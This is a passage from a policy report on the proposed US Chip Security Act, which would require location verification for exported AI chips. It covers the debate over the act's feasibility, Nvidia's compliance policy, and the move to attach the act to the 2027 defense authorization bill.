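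The act would apply far more widely than the draft's monitoring condition. The draft made monitoring one of the conditions for avoiding a license, and only for small installations. The act would cover every advanced chip sent abroad, with or without a license, and would give the buyer nothing in return. An August 2025 version, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), applied its reporting duty to anyone with a license "or other authorization", which would have included exporters using a license exception.

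### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters argue that smuggling matters because China is short of computing power. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, quotes the former official Chris McGuire, who estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the ratio to reach seventeen by 2027. If McGuire is right, each smuggled chip is worth a lot to a Chinese developer. That strengthens the case for detecting smuggling, but it also means smugglers can afford to spend more on defeating the checks.

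The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could implement the safeguards. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

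Foster has an interest in the bill and was recalling a conversation, but Nvidia's later conduct makes the account easier to believe. On November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). A new head of compliance would report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board.

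Nvidia's policy is the closest anyone has come to putting the draft's monitoring condition into practice. Nvidia monitors the chips after delivery, using a service that was optional a year earlier and is now compulsory for these customers. But Nvidia set the policy itself and can change it. The policy is also aimed at cloud companies, whereas the draft's exemption would also have covered a university with three racks. The policy suggests that monitoring is practical when customers cooperate and their chips are online. It is much weaker evidence that monitoring would catch a smuggler who disconnects the chips.

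Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. This objection is stronger against the original bill than against the committee's version, because an audit adds no code to a chip. But Commerce could still choose a built-in mechanism, and the risk would then depend on how well Nvidia and AMD designed it.

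The industry is divided. A group of companies signed a letter in favor of the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One signatory, GeoComply, which sells location verification and so could expect to benefit, called better verification a straightforward win for American security and industry. The same article quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips.

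### The annual defense bill

The committee approved the act in a standalone vote in March 2026, and news reports from November and December mention no later one. Its supporters instead tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported on July 15 that a package of amendments to the Senate version would include it. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, on sales of AI chips to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment.

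China immediately called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, Tiahrt urged Congress to leave the chip measures out of the defense bill to protect the American industry (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

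On December 3, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where members of both parties asked about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

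Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the bills' supporters needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal wrote on December 4 that Congress could release the combined text within days. If the act becomes law in December 2026 with its one-year deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to start requiring the checks.
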